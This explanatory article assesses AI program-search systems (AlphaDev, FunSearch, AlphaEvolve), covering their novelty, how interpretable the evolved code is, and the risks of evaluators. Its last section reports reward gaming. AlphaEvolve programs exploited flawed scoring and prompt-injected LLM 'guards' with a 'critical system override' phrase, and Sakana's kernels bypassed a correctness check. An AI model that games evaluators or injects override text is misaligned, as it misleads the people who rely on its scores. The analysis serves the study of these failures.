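Most of the speed-up in libc++ came from removing branches, an old technique. Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues had already used branchless sorting networks as the last step of quicksort, and measured significant speed-ups, in *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries* (2015). They explained that sorting networks have no real advantage in the number of comparisons and swaps, but suit processors that have conditional moves and can execute several instructions at once.

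The swap move was AlphaDev's own contribution, but it too resembles a familiar method, the textbook insertion sort. It takes two numbers already in order and inserts a third where it belongs. AlphaDev's VarSort4 likewise sorts three numbers and inserts a fourth. AlphaDev found a way to write the insertion with one fewer instruction than an ordinary sorting network needs.

Readers disagreed about how much credit AlphaDev's sorting results deserved. Bjarnason (2023), in *AlphaDev uncovered new sorting algorithms that led to improvements in the LLVM*, reposted a comment from someone with experience of sorting, who wrote that "No new algorithms were uncovered". Justine (2023), who writes a C library, described the work in *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm* as superoptimization, the search for the shortest or fastest machine code for a task, and thought it well deserved the attention.

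The publicity also emphasized that nobody had changed these routines for over a decade. That is true of the three small routines but not of `std::sort` as a whole. In late 2021, LLVM's developers fixed a serious flaw, first reported in 2014, that made the function extremely slow on certain inputs. For programs that hit those inputs, the fix mattered far more than saving an instruction.

Still, an ordinary compiler would not have found the saving. Ullrich and Hack explain that compilers routinely delete unnecessary copies, but that deleting this one requires reasoning about what the minimum and maximum of several numbers must be.

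A chatbot could apparently do that reasoning. In June 2023, the computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos reported on social media that GPT-4 had suggested deleting the same `mov` when he gave it the longer program and asked for improvements. This is an easier task than AlphaDev's, which was to build a program from nothing. Mankowitz and colleagues make the same distinction. In their experiments, an older search method matched AlphaDev's fixed-length sorts when it started from a working program, which they argue gives a search a "substantial advantage".

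That answers the objection about AlphaDev as a search method, but it doesn't make the discovered program any more novel, because anyone who wanted a faster sort3 in 2023 could already start from a working one.

Ullrich and Hack later showed that even a search from nothing didn't need a neural network.

| Search method | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDev | 6 minutes | 30 minutes | about 17.5 hours |
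| AlphaDev's older rival, given a working program | 0.4 seconds | 0.6 seconds | about 6 hours |
| Ullrich and Hack | 0.1 seconds | 2.4 seconds | 11 minutes |

The times in the last row come from one ordinary computer, while AlphaDev used hundreds of Google's AI chips. Ullrich and Hack got these times by using a shortcut that can discard some of the best programs. At each length, it keeps only programs that have brought the six, 24 or 120 possible orderings about as close to sorted as the best program one step shorter. The shortcut works well for sorting but has no obvious equivalent for other problems.

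Their other results are more favorable to AlphaDev. They tried a wide range of general-purpose tools, including constraint solvers, planners and a well-known superoptimizer, and none could produce a program that sorts four numbers. AlphaDev did so without a method designed only for sorting. The same system also worked on VarInt, the routine for decoding integers, where it found a program with 27 instructions, compared with 31 in the human benchmark, that ran about three times as fast on single values. The search method was therefore a real advance in 2023, even though the sort3 program was a small one.

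### Was the bin-packing problem open?

FunSearch's bin-packing heuristics clearly beat best fit on the test data, but Herrmann and Pallez question the significance of that result. Researchers have long studied online bin packing, but their average-case analyses usually assume that the packer doesn't know the distribution of item sizes. FunSearch tuned each heuristic to one known distribution, which is a different and easier problem.

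When earlier researchers assumed a known distribution, they nearly always chose sizes spread evenly between zero and some maximum. Herrmann and Pallez cite a 1984 result by Bentley and others that first fit and best fit are almost perfect when no item is larger than half a bin. With high probability, the wasted space then stays below a fixed amount however many items arrive, so a better heuristic could have saved very little space.

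FunSearch's two distributions, a uniform one with a minimum item size and a Weibull, leave more room for improvement. Both produce few or no small items, so the small gaps that best fit leaves usually stay empty. Herrmann and Pallez found no earlier work on online packing with a known distribution of either kind, and they think this is most plausibly because nobody had considered the question important. Beating best fit on these distributions therefore didn't solve an established open problem.

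They also show that a competitive solution takes little effort. Their own rule has two adjustable thresholds, which they set by trying combinations on each distribution.

| Test data | Advantage over best fit | Advantage over FunSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, sizes 20 to 100 | 2.71% | 0.71% |
| Weibull | 3.39% | 0.12% |

All of their experiments, including the choice of thresholds, ran in a few minutes on a laptop, while FunSearch needed millions of samples from a language model. The comparison isn't entirely even, because they developed the rule by studying FunSearch's heuristics. They acknowledge that knowing a better solution existed may have helped. On the Weibull data, FunSearch had already achieved nearly all of the gain.

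Best fit is also still better for short sequences. On the uniform data, FunSearch's heuristic did worse on average when there were fewer than 90 items, because leaving room for future items helps only if enough of them arrive.

In FunSearch's defence, the uniform instances follow a public benchmark, so its makers didn't invent an easy test, although researchers had mostly used that benchmark for offline packing. The FunSearch paper's abstract makes its claim about "established open problems" straight after the cap-set result, and presents bin packing as a sign that the method is general. Also, a company usually has its own mix of jobs or parcels that no researcher has studied, and a cheap way to produce a good heuristic for it is useful whether or not the problem is famous. Herrmann and Pallez accept this last point and call the search method original, but they object to the words "mathematical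 discovery".

### The cap-set record had a history

Mathematicians had worked on cap sets for decades before FunSearch. Giuseppe Pellegrino proved around 1970 that the maximum size in four dimensions is 20. Mathematicians found the maximum for five dimensions in 2002 and for six in 2008. Yves Edel raised the lower bound on the growth rate to 2.2174 in 2004, and Fred Tyrrell raised it to 2.2180 in 2022. FunSearch raised the same bound to 2.2202, a gain more than three times Tyrrell's.

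FunSearch's technique for building large cap sets came partly from earlier work. Edel had introduced the admissible sets that turn small cap sets into large ones, and Tyrrell had improved the method. FunSearch found larger admissible sets to use in it. The eight-dimensional cap set of 512 points relied less on earlier constructions, because FunSearch didn't build it from smaller sets.

Later work that builds on a result is also evidence of how much it contributed. Holden's nine-dimensional record and Lu's bound on the growth rate both use the 512-point set as a building block. Herrmann and Pallez looked for similar follow-up work on bin packing. By October 2025, 744 papers had cited FunSearch, and 91 of them mentioned bin packing. Several of those proposed better ways to evolve heuristics with language models, and others tested how well the heuristics worked, but Herrmann and Pallez found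 none that built on the ideas in FunSearch's heuristics.

### Multiplying 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result looks less original at first, because a method with 48 multiplications is older than Strassen's. In 1968, Shmuel Winograd used the identity

$$x_1y_1+x_2y_2=(x_1+y_2)(x_2+y_1)-x_1x_2-y_1y_2$$

It replaces two multiplications with three, but the last two products can be reused if the *x*'s come from a row of one matrix and the *y*'s from a column of the other. The product *x*₁*x*₂ is the same for every column, and *y*₁*y*₂ is the same for every row.

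Each of the 16 entries in the answer is a sum of four products, grouped into two pairs. Each pair needs one new multiplication, which makes 32. Each of the four rows and four columns also needs two reusable products, which adds 16 for a total of 48. In 1970, Abraham Waksman reduced this to 46.

These methods work only if the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Expanding the right-hand side of Winograd's identity gives *y*₂*x*₂, where the left-hand side has *x*₂*y*₂. These are equal for ordinary numbers. But in a recursive method the entries are matrices, whose order does matter, so Winograd's and Waksman's identities fail. Winograd's identity also saves at most half of the multiplications, however large the matrices, so the number of multiplications still grows as *n*³.

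AlphaEvolve's scheme, like Strassen's, never reverses the order of factors in a product, so it works recursively. The right comparison is therefore with Strassen's 49 multiplications, and the claim of a first improvement in 56 years is fair if it refers to schemes of this kind. For a single pair of 4 × 4 matrices of ordinary numbers, Waksman's scheme still uses fewer multiplications, 46.

The complex numbers in AlphaEvolve's scheme turned out to be unnecessary. In June 2025, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic published a version with 48 multiplications that uses only rational weights. They derived it from AlphaEvolve's scheme by a change of coordinates. If P, Q and R are invertible matrices, then

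$$(PAQ^{-1})(QBR^{-1})=P(AB)R^{-1}$$

One can therefore transform A and B, apply any multiplication scheme, and undo the transformation at the end. Building these steps into the scheme's weights changes the weights but not the number of multiplications. A suitable choice of P, Q and R removes the imaginary parts. The new version works wherever division by 2 is possible, so multiplying real matrices no longer requires complex intermediate steps.

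Within weeks, people were building on AlphaEvolve's scheme for multiplying 4×4 matrices, working from the scheme itself rather than the program that found it. The scheme achieves a better score and provides a usable technique, but its coefficients don't explain why 48 multiplications are enough.

### Rivals to AlphaEvolve's other constructions

In the 2025 white paper, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction on about 75% of its mathematical problems and beat it on about 20%. Several of those improvements were soon surpassed.

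One AlphaEvolve result concerned sums and differences of sets of whole numbers. For the set 0, 1 and 3, adding any two members, including a member to itself, gives six different sums, and subtracting them in the same way gives seven different differences. Mathematicians want to know how far the differences can outnumber the sums, and measure this by an exponent whose exact value is unknown. AlphaEvolve raised the lower bound on the exponent from 1.14465 to 1.1584 with a set of 54,265 numbers. Before the end of the same month, Robert Gerbicz's *Sums and differences of sets (improvement over AlphaEvolve)* (2025) raised it to 1.173050, a slightly larger improvement than AlphaEvolve's. His set has more than 10⁴³⁵⁴⁶ members, far too many for a computer to list, so he described it by a rule and counted the sums and differences mathematically.

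Standard software has also caught up on some of the geometry problems, such as arranging shapes or points as compactly as possible. In *Global Optimization for Combinatorial Geometry Problems Revisited in the Era of LLMs* (2026), Timo Berthold and colleagues wrote several of these problems as ordinary equations and inequalities and gave them to two solvers, FICO Xpress and SCIP. The unmodified solvers matched AlphaEvolve's results and improved on several. Some of the researchers work for FICO, which sells Xpress, but anyone can check an arrangement of points by measuring it.

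To use a solver, someone must first express the problem in a form it accepts. AlphaEvolve does not require this step, but the step was straightforward for these problems, so AlphaEvolve's records partly reflect how little people had tried to beat the old ones.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) questions the value of evolutionary search. In one of its baselines, a language model writes many independent programs, with no evolution, and the best one is kept. Simple methods like this matched or beat much more elaborate systems on mathematical bounds. How a person had set up the search and how much expert knowledge the prompt contained mattered most. In contrast, AlphaEvolve did worse without evolution in Google DeepMind's own tests. Those tests covered only two problems, however, and the value of evolution may well depend on the problem and the model.

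AlphaEvolve's users have since made more modest claims for it. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner wrote with Google DeepMind's support, covers 67 problems. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solutions to most of them and found better ones for several. The paper emphasises AlphaEvolve's breadth and how little time each problem took to prepare. Gerbicz's construction and the solver results don't conflict with that claim, since each required an expert who knew which method suited the problem.

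## Can experts understand the programs by reading them?

FunSearch's makers got most of their improvement on the growth rate of cap sets by reading one of its programs. The program builds the full admissible set of type (12, 7). It gives each word of 12 digits a priority by adding up many small penalties, of which this is one (with the list of digits renamed `word`):

```python
for i in range(n):
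    if word[i] == 2 and word[i - 4] != 0:
        score -= 0.98 ** (30 - i % 4)
```

In Python, a negative index counts back from the end, so when `i` is 0, `word[i - 4]` is the digit in position 8. Positions 0, 4 and 8 therefore form a ring, as do 1, 5 and 9, and so on. The function compares only digits in the same ring, and it uses `i` only through its remainder after division by 4, which is the same for every position in a ring. Rotating the three digits of a ring produces the same penalties in a different order, so the word's priority doesn't change.

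Alex Novikov, one of the researchers, recalls in *AI Finds A Way* that this led the team to ask whether the admissible *set* had the same symmetry. It might not have had it, because the skeleton adds words one at a time and each addition can rule out others, including rotated copies of words already chosen. The team checked and found that the set was symmetric.

The researchers then searched only for symmetric sets, which means accepting or rejecting a word together with all its rotations. For words of 24 digits, this reduces the number of separate choices from about 282 billion to 214 million. The restricted searches account for about four-fifths of FunSearch's total improvement.

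Nobody had to understand the whole function to do this. The argument about rotations holds for any constants, so the reader can ignore the 0.98 and the 30.

The 512-point cap set was harder to explain. Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed that the priority of a vector depends on whether the same digit appears at matching distances from its two ends. They simplified the code by hand and derived an explicit construction of the set, which shares some properties with the largest cap set in six dimensions. But Jordan Ellenberg, who worked on FunSearch, and four other mathematicians wrote in *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* that they still had no satisfying explanation of why the set is so large, and that there may not be one.

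### Decompiling a program about permutations

That paper, which is about a different problem, contains the best example so far of experts getting an idea from an evolved program.

The numbers 0 to *n* − 1 can be written in different orders, and a step swaps two of them so that the larger one comes first. Occasionally, all the orders that lie on paths of such steps from a starting order to a finishing order fit together like the corners of a cube in *d* dimensions. Each corner is then a setting of *d* independent on-off switches, which are all off at the start and all on at the finish. For example, the paths from 0 2 1 3 to 3 1 2 0 give a cube with *d* = 4, whose corners are 16 of the 24 possible orders of four numbers. The mathematicians wanted to know how large *d* can be.

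They searched for pairs of orders with a high *d-invariant*, which is quick to compute and equals *d* when the orders form a cube. Their own best construction reached 2*n* − 4 for even *n* and 2*n* − 5 for odd *n*.

Their first runs used FunSearch, with a prompt that asked for short code. A run for *n* = 11 produced a three-line function that reached 17. One of its lists starts at `n//3` (*n* divided by 3, rounded down). A second run, for *n* = 13, changed this to `n//4` and reached 21. Comparing the two programs led the mathematicians to try other starting points by hand, and they found that 3 worked best for every *n*. Both programs had already been using 3, since 11//3 and 13//4 both equal 3. The edited program matched the known 2*n* − 5 but did not improve on it.

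One of the function's three lines had no effect on the result. It built a third list, but the problem calls for only two, and the evaluator discarded the extra one.

The team then moved to AlphaEvolve, which scored each program on every *n* from 10 to 50. Overnight, it found a program that did much better than 2*n*. The team had stopped asking for short code in the prompt, so the program was long, and most of it was useless. It contained an optimisation routine that the mathematicians believe almost never ran, and a search through a large family of constructions that always returned the same one.

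They made progress by studying both the program's outputs and its code. In the outputs, doubling *n* doubled the d-invariant and added *n*. In the code, they found the small part responsible for the result. When *n* is a power of 2, that part writes each position in binary and reverses the digits. For *n* = 8, position 1 is 001, which reverses to 100, so the number in position 1 is 4. The whole starting order is 0 4 2 6 1 5 3 7, and the finishing order is the same list backwards.

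| *n* | Earlier construction | Digit reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12 | 12 |
| 16 | 28 | 32 |
| 64 | 124 | 192 |
| 1,024 | 2,044 | 5,120 |

The mathematicians then proved that this gives a cube for every power of 2. They also described exactly which orders are its corners, and found that researchers in numerical integration and mathematical finance already used the same orders for other purposes. A cube of dimension *d* has 2*ᵈ* corners, and there are only *n*! orders, so *d* is always less than *n* log₂ *n*. The new construction gives a cube whose dimension is half of that bound.

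Williamson (2026), in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, describes the work as "decompiling" the Python program into something with human meaning, and says it took several days. The readers were five specialists who already suspected that high d-invariants were related to cubes. They had found the pair for *n* = 8 themselves, but hadn't noticed the binary pattern. They noticed it when they saw a program that computed the same pair for binary numbers of any length.

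Some earlier AlphaEvolve programs in the logs also computed the digit reversal, but the search dropped them because they did badly when *n* was not a power of 2. A score that rewards good results on all inputs can therefore favour a long program that handles awkward cases over one that contains little except the important idea.

The five mathematicians doubt it was a coincidence that this program was easy to interpret, gave a much better result and generalised to every power of 2. They say small improvements on heavily studied problems are usually harder to interpret. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* notes that searching among programs can favour simple, structured solutions, but that when the best solution has no simple description, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for it by trial and error. Reading one of those programs shows how it searched but may not explain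 why the object it found is good.

### c12: a long function with a short meaning

Bin-packing heuristics are meant to be used directly, so the only thing to explain is the code. Herrmann and Pallez tried to understand the two heuristics that FunSearch's makers had published as their best.

The first one, called c12, is the heuristic from the earlier example with bins of capacity 150 and items of size 20 to 100. In the code below, `gap` is the room left in a bin after adding the item. One line replaces three branches of the original that return the same value.

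```python
def c12(gap):
    if gap <= 2:  return 4
    if gap <= 3:  return 3
    if gap <= 5:  return 2
    if gap <= 7:  return 1
    if gap <= 9:  return 0.9
    if gap <= 12: return 0.95
    if gap <= 15: return 0.97
    if gap <= 21: return 0.98
    return 0.99
```

Anyone can follow these lines, but a careful reader may waste time on the scores between 0.9 and 0.98, wondering why a gap of 8 would be worse than a gap of 20. The difference doesn't matter in practice because an empty bin is always available. Even the largest item leaves a gap of 50 there, so some bin always scores at least 0.99, and a bin that would have a gap of 8 to 21 can never win. Herrmann and Pallez point out that the lines for those gaps can be deleted, but deleting them safely requires knowing about the empty bin, which is in the fixed outer program and not in c12.

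What remains is short:

- If the item would leave a gap of 7 or less in some bin, use the bin where it fits most tightly.
- Otherwise, use the oldest bin where it would leave a gap of more than 21.

The first rule is best fit and the second is first fit. The simplified version doesn't quite match c12 because c12 scores some different gaps equally, for example 4 and 5, and then chooses the older bin. In 1,000 tests with 500 items each, the simplified version used the same number of bins as c12 68.8% of the time and never differed by more than one. Both used about 2% fewer bins than best fit.

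This works because no item is smaller than 20, so any gap smaller than that is wasted. It makes sense to close off a bin only when the wasted gap would be very small, and otherwise to leave enough room for another item.

### c14: a threshold that is not in the code

The second heuristic, c14, is for bins of capacity 100 and item sizes from a Weibull distribution. It is only a few lines long, and much harder to understand. For an item of size *s* and a bin with room *b*, it first computes

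$$f(s,b)=\frac{(c-b)^2}{s}+b^2\left(\frac{1}{s^2}+\frac{1}{s^3}\right)$$

where *c* is the capacity, 100. It then reverses the sign of this score for every bin except those that the item would fill exactly. Up to this point one can still say what the function does. Over nearly all of its range, *f* falls as the room increases, so with the sign reversed the emptiest bin scores highest. The heuristic would fill a bin exactly if it could and otherwise open a new one.

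The last line subtracts the score of the previous bin in the list from each bin's score. Herrmann and Pallez say that c14 can't be interpreted from its code beyond this point. A bin's score now depends on its neighbour, which is determined only by the order in which the bins were opened.

For example, an item of size 40 arrives when two open bins have room for it, one with 50 left and the other with 80. The two rows below differ only in which bin comes first.

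| Order of bins | Score, 50 left | Score, 80 left | Score, first empty bin | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 80, empty | −64.1 | 50.0 | 7.7 | the bin with 80 left |
| 80, 50, empty | −50.0 | −14.1 | 57.7 | a new bin |

In the second row, c14 picks the empty bin because the bin before it is fairly full. To predict c14's choice, a reader would have to keep track of the whole list of bins, which amounts to running the program.

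Herrmann and Pallez noticed that c14 tends to put items in emptier bins, so they ran it and compared it item by item with *worst fit*, which puts each item in the open bin with the most room. Over 50,000 items, when both heuristics used an open bin, it was usually the same one. But c14 often opened a new bin when worst fit didn't. In those cases, the gap that worst fit would have left was mostly below about 20.

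Herrmann and Pallez summarise c14 as filling a bin exactly if possible, otherwise using the emptiest open bin if the gap would be more than 20, and otherwise opening a new bin. Neither 20 nor any similar number appears in the code. The threshold comes from how the scores of neighbouring bins interact over a long run. The summary is approximate, with an error that they call non-negligible. For instance, it gets the second row of the table wrong, since the bin with 80 left would still have had a gap of 40.

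This work took expertise in scheduling and several rounds of experiments, and the researchers published only the experiments that worked. They conclude that the job was no different from studying a black box. An auditor given a neural network instead of c14 could have run the same comparison with worst fit.

### The EoH heuristic

The third heuristic in their study comes from *Evolution of Heuristics* (2024), or EoH, a system similar to FunSearch that makes the language model describe each heuristic in one sentence before writing the code. It evolved its heuristic on the same five Weibull sequences. With *g* for the gap, *b* − *s*, the score is

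$$\frac{b}{(e^{g}+0.7)\,e^{g}}+\frac{s}{b}\sqrt{g}+(0.5\text{ if }b>4s)$$

Herrmann and Pallez find this less opaque than c14, because it depends only on the item and the bin, but still largely hard to explain. More of it can be explained with some algebra than they suggest. The first term matters only for tiny gaps. The second rises until the gap is as large as the item, then falls. In FunSearch's outer program, an empty bin is always available. For an item of size 40, the empty bin scores 3.10, and an open bin scores higher only if the gap would be 0, 1 or at least 27. For an item of size 30, the gap has to be 0, 1 or at least 13. An item of 50 or more goes into a new bin unless it fits almost exactly in an open one.

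The EoH heuristic also puts each item where it fits tightly or leaves plenty of room, but how much room counts as "plenty" depends on the item. A reader with a calculator can therefore predict where it will put the next item. To do the same for c14, the reader would need the full list of bins.

The comments in the EoH code are less helpful. One describes a line as penalising large bins, but the line actually favours bins with very large gaps. It adds 0.8 to their scores and 0.3 to the others, and the item goes into the bin with the highest score.

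### Two thresholds instead

The rule with which Herrmann and Pallez beat all three heuristics has two thresholds, *a* and *b* (no longer the room in a bin):

1. If the gap would be at most *a* in some bin, use the tightest fit.
2. Otherwise, use a bin where the gap would be at least *b*, chosen by first fit, best fit or worst fit.
3. If there is no such bin, open a new one.

For the uniform data, the best settings were *a* = 5 and *b* = 24, with first fit in the second step. For the Weibull data, they were *a* = 1 and *b* = 21, with worst fit in the second step. These settings produced the margins over c12, c14 and best fit given earlier, and the Weibull version also beat the EoH heuristic by 0.15%. Several other combinations did about as well, so the exact values aren't critical.

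Herrmann and Pallez hypothesize that the rule works because few items are small enough to fill a small gap and because many items are still to come. If so, its advantage should disappear on short sequences, and it does. The rule should also work on other distributions with few small items. When they tried several more uniform and Weibull distributions, the best version of the rule beat every other heuristic in the comparison. This second test favors the rule, though, because they chose new thresholds for each distribution but did not evolve new versions of c12 and c14. They acknowledge that their own rule would also do badly on a new distribution if its thresholds stayed fixed.

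Someone who understands the rule can also explain how it fails. If every item is smaller than *b*, the rule stops filling bins while they still have room. Herrmann and Pallez calculate that it may then use up to *c*/(*c* − *b*) times as many bins as necessary, where *c* is the bin capacity. With the Weibull settings, that is 100/79, or about 27% more than necessary. They give no such calculation for c14, and it's hard to see how to start one.

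### The machine suggests and people explain

FunSearch's makers could reply that they meant the system to be used this way. In their account of the symmetry, FunSearch produces a solution, and researchers examine it, note interesting features and use them to improve the next search. Herrmann and Pallez accept that their own study, which started from evolved heuristics and ended with a better one, seems to support this process.

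Herrmann and Pallez conclude that the heuristics gave them a head start, by showing that something could beat best fit, but not an insight. They say the useful pattern wasn't written in the code and that they found it only by watching the heuristics run. This is convincing for c14 but less so for c12, where a reader who remembers the empty bin can find both thresholds, 7 and 21, in the code. In the 2023 FunSearch paper, Romera-Paredes and colleagues had already described this strategy in several of their heuristics and explained that it avoids small gaps that are unlikely ever to be filled. Herrmann and Pallez later made this explanation precise and tested it.

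Their test for interpretability, whether a reader could have predicted from the code that it would beat best fit, is also very strict. Best fit itself might not pass. It takes one sentence to state, yet the 1984 paper by Bentley and colleagues on how well it and first fit perform on average has the word "unexpected" in its title. A fairer test for an auditor would separate predicting the next decision from predicting the total. A reader can predict the next decision of best fit, c12 and the EoH heuristic, but can predict neither the next decision nor the total for c14.

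In the two mathematical cases, the symmetry and the digit reversal, people used the code as a source of conjectures and then checked or proved them separately, so it didn't matter that much of the code remained unexplained. Someone who has to approve a bin-packing heuristic for use can't ignore the unexplained parts, because they affect what it does. The c14 example is therefore more relevant to auditing. The AlphaDev sort3 routine is an unusually easy case, which one can check by hand on 13 inputs.

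### Longer code, and ways to shorten it

Evolved programs tend to grow longer. Researchers in genetic programming, the older method of evolving programs by random changes, call this *bloat*, and *LLM-Meta-SR* (2025) reports the same tendency when language models write the code. Its length control improved both the search and the readability of the results.

*DiSciPLE* (Mall, Phoo and colleagues, 2025) evolved programs that estimate quantities such as population density from satellite images. Repeatedly combining and modifying the programs left them large and full of redundant code, so the team built an automatic simplifier that deletes any calculation that can't affect the returned value. Each program returns a list of features, which a simple regression combines. The simplifier also drops features whose regression weight is less than 5% of the largest, then deletes the code they leave unused.

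Simplifying the programs during the search reduced the error in estimating population density by 9%, both in regions like those used for training and in distant ones. Mall and colleagues suggest that irrelevant features distract the language model when it combines two programs. If so, shorter code helps the search as well as the reader. The programs still call a neural network to recognise things like roads and houses in the images, and a reader can't tell from the Python how the network does this.

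A simplifier of this kind would not have helped much with c12, because c12's useless branches affect the returned score. They are useless only because a bin with that score is never chosen.

Other researchers measure complexity instead of removing it. *Code Evolution Graphs* (2025) tracks 20 features of the code over a run, including its length and the number of separate paths through it. *InferenceEvolve* (2026) evolves statistical methods for estimating cause and effect. Because a long program might still express a simple method, it has three language models describe each program in a paragraph, as if for a scientific paper, and compares the paragraph's length with the code's.

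*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to write programs that predict how people and language models play repeated rock-paper-scissors. It scored each program's simplicity with Halstead effort, a formula based on how many operations and variables the code contains. For interpretation, it used the simplest program that still fitted the data well, rather than the one with the best fit, and treated it as a hypothesis about the players. An engineer choosing a heuristic could likewise accept slightly worse performance to get a program that people can explain.

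*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) examined the histories of many searches. On mathematical problems, a program from the middle of a run often matched or beat the final program once its constants were tuned with a standard method. Much of the late progress therefore consists of adjusting constants, so a reader looking for the main idea may do better with an earlier version. The study also repeated the prompts that had led to breakthroughs. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but it usually recovered much of the improvement with a different one. Some of the puzzling details in a discovered program are therefore accidental, and another run would have produced different ones.

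These measures all assess the code or a model's description of it. None tests whether a person can predict what the program will do, which is how Kim and colleagues define interpretability.

Language models can also write the explanation. *EvoSpeak* (2025) uses one to turn evolved scheduling formulas into plain-language reports, in the hope that users will trust the formulas more. But a fluent report can be wrong, as the comment in the EoH heuristic was, and a reader who can't follow the formula has no way to notice the error.

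Comments are more useful when the code is simple enough for readers to check them against it. *Dream-COP* (2026) includes a bin-packing rule written by GPT-6-Luna, a much newer model than the one behind c14, for items from the same kind of Weibull distribution. The rule gives a large bonus for an exact fit and otherwise penalises any gap smaller than 45. This threshold is named `scrap_limit` in the code, and according to a comment, future items will typically be about that size. The comment leaves out that the rule also subtracts the gap itself from the score. A reader can work out with a few lines of algebra, and no experiments, that the two penalties together make the best inexact fit one that leaves a gap of 37 or 38, not 45.

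## What happens when the evaluator is the only check?

A search keeps whatever scores well, even when the score and the intended task come apart. It doesn't take much for this to happen. The older search method that Mankowitz and colleagues compared with AlphaDev looked for the program with the lowest cost

$$c = E + \alpha L$$

where *E* measures sorting errors, *L* is the number of instructions and α is a weight that somebody has to choose. Suppose *E* is the number of elements left in the wrong place across the 13 test sequences for sort3. A correct program of 17 instructions then costs 17α. An empty program leaves every list as it was, with 20 elements in the wrong place, so it costs 20. If α is greater than about 1.18, the empty program wins, even though the search has done exactly what it was built to do.

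A program can score well through a flaw in the evaluator instead of by doing the intended task, which is called *evaluator exploitation*. A good score can also hide a *generalisation failure*, where the score is accurate for the tested inputs but the program does badly on others. Running the same evaluator again reveals neither problem. Addressing them requires a better scoring method for exploitation and different test inputs for generalisation failure.

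*AI Finds A Way* collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems and traces both breakthroughs and exploits to the same optimisation process. It says machine-learning methods "often give you what you asked for but not what you wanted".

### Scores that beat a theorem

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* describes several exploits among AlphaEvolve's 67 problems. The first problem the team tried was to find a function that overlaps heavily with a shifted copy of itself, for every shift between 0 and 1. The score was the smallest overlap divided by the square of the area under the function. Mathematicians had already proved that this ratio can't exceed 0.411.

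AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the areas by numerical integration, which samples a function at a limited number of points. If a curve has tall, thin spikes between those points, the evaluator greatly underestimates the area in this ratio and gives too high a score. The runs always ended with a highly irregular function that exploited the integration method and got an impossibly high score.

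Georgiev and colleagues say that if they tried the problem again, they would allow only step functions with steps of a fixed width. This would remove the flaw, because the area of a step function is a simple sum. Its overlap with a shifted copy changes linearly between whole-step shifts, so checking those few shifts gives the smallest overlap exactly.

Another exploit involved a problem about triangles in large graphs. A graph is a set of points, some pairs of which are joined by lines. Its *edge density* is the share of pairs that are joined, and its *triangle density* is the share of triples that form a triangle. The problem is to find the lowest possible triangle density for each edge density. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 graphs. The evaluator plotted each graph as a point using its two densities, joined neighbouring points with straight lines and measured the area underneath. A smaller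 area was better.

Connecting the points with straight lines was a mistake, because the true curve bulges upwards between certain points. A graph with an edge density of 1/2 can have no triangles, and at 2/3 the minimum triangle density is 22.2%. Halfway between, at 58.3%, the true minimum is 11.9%, but the straight line gives 11.1%, which no graph can achieve. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible. The team noticed the error when AlphaEvolve's area came out smaller than the proven optimum.

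To fix this, the team drew a horizontal line to the left of each point and a line with a slope of 3 to the right, and measured the area below all of these lines. Known inequalities guarantee that the true curve never rises above any of them, so no choice of points can score below the area under the true curve. With only the two points above, the lines give 22.2% at the halfway mark, which is too high, but adding points lowers it towards the true value. AlphaEvolve then converged to the correct curve.

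In both cases, a proven limit made the score implausible, which exposed the exploit. Most engineering problems have no known limit, so a delivery-routing program whose score was 10% too good would probably look like a success.

A surprising score can also mean that the researchers made a mistake. In a problem about the roots of polynomials, Georgiev and colleagues thought they knew exactly which constants made an inequality true, and used AlphaEvolve to try to confirm this by finding polynomials that ruled out all the others. The polynomials it found did not quite rule them all out. When the researchers examined these polynomials, they realised they had overlooked the problem's condition that the roots must add up to zero. They proposed two corrected inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

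### Exploits in plain English

Georgiev and colleagues also let AlphaEvolve write programs that call language models, in experiments where the evaluator itself relied on cheap language models.

In a guessing game, each program had to identify a hidden mathematical function. It could see the function's value at a point for a penalty, or, for a larger penalty, question an "oracle", a language model that had been given the function and told not to reveal it. Early programs asked sensible questions, such as whether the function was periodic. But the oracle sometimes gave the answer away, with replies that began "Deciding whether the function 1/(x+6) is periodic". Eventually, the best programs were the ones that tricked the oracle into revealing the function fastest.

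The team then limited the oracle to "yes" or "no" and counted any other reply as "yes". This seemed to work better, but the cheap model often got harder questions wrong, which made the score less reliable.

The other experiment used a logic puzzle. Three guards stand in front of three doors hiding $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and one tells the truth only about door A. A program may ask two yes-or-no questions before choosing a door. The evaluator scored each program by its average winnings across all 36 arrangements, with language models playing the guards.

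AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that guarantees $110 if the guards follow the rules. It scored only $83, because the models playing the guards mishandled questions of the form "If I were to ask you..., would you say yes?" Simpler wording raised the score to $94. AlphaEvolve explicitly described its later proposals as prompt injection, which means overriding a model's instructions with text in its input. The last one told the guard that a "critical system override" required it to tell the truth, and scored the full $110.

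The last program would fail against guards who followed the puzzle's rules, because the liar would lie. The evaluator had given this incorrect program $110 and the correct strategy $83. The final score wasn't suspicious, because a perfect program should earn $110. But the questions are in English, so anyone who read the program would see the trick immediately.

### Caught by rerunning the code

In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to write and evolve kernels for Nvidia's chips. Sakana reported that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as common versions of the same operations. Speed-ups that large were a warning sign, and when other programmers reran the published code outside Sakana's evaluator, one kernel with a reported speed-up of about 150 times turned out to be slower than the original. Sakana then acknowledged that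 its system had exploited a flaw in how the evaluator handled memory, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

FunSearch blocked some shortcuts in advance with the cap-set skeleton and with rules such as the ban on using the number of bins in Weibull heuristics.

### Repairing the evaluator

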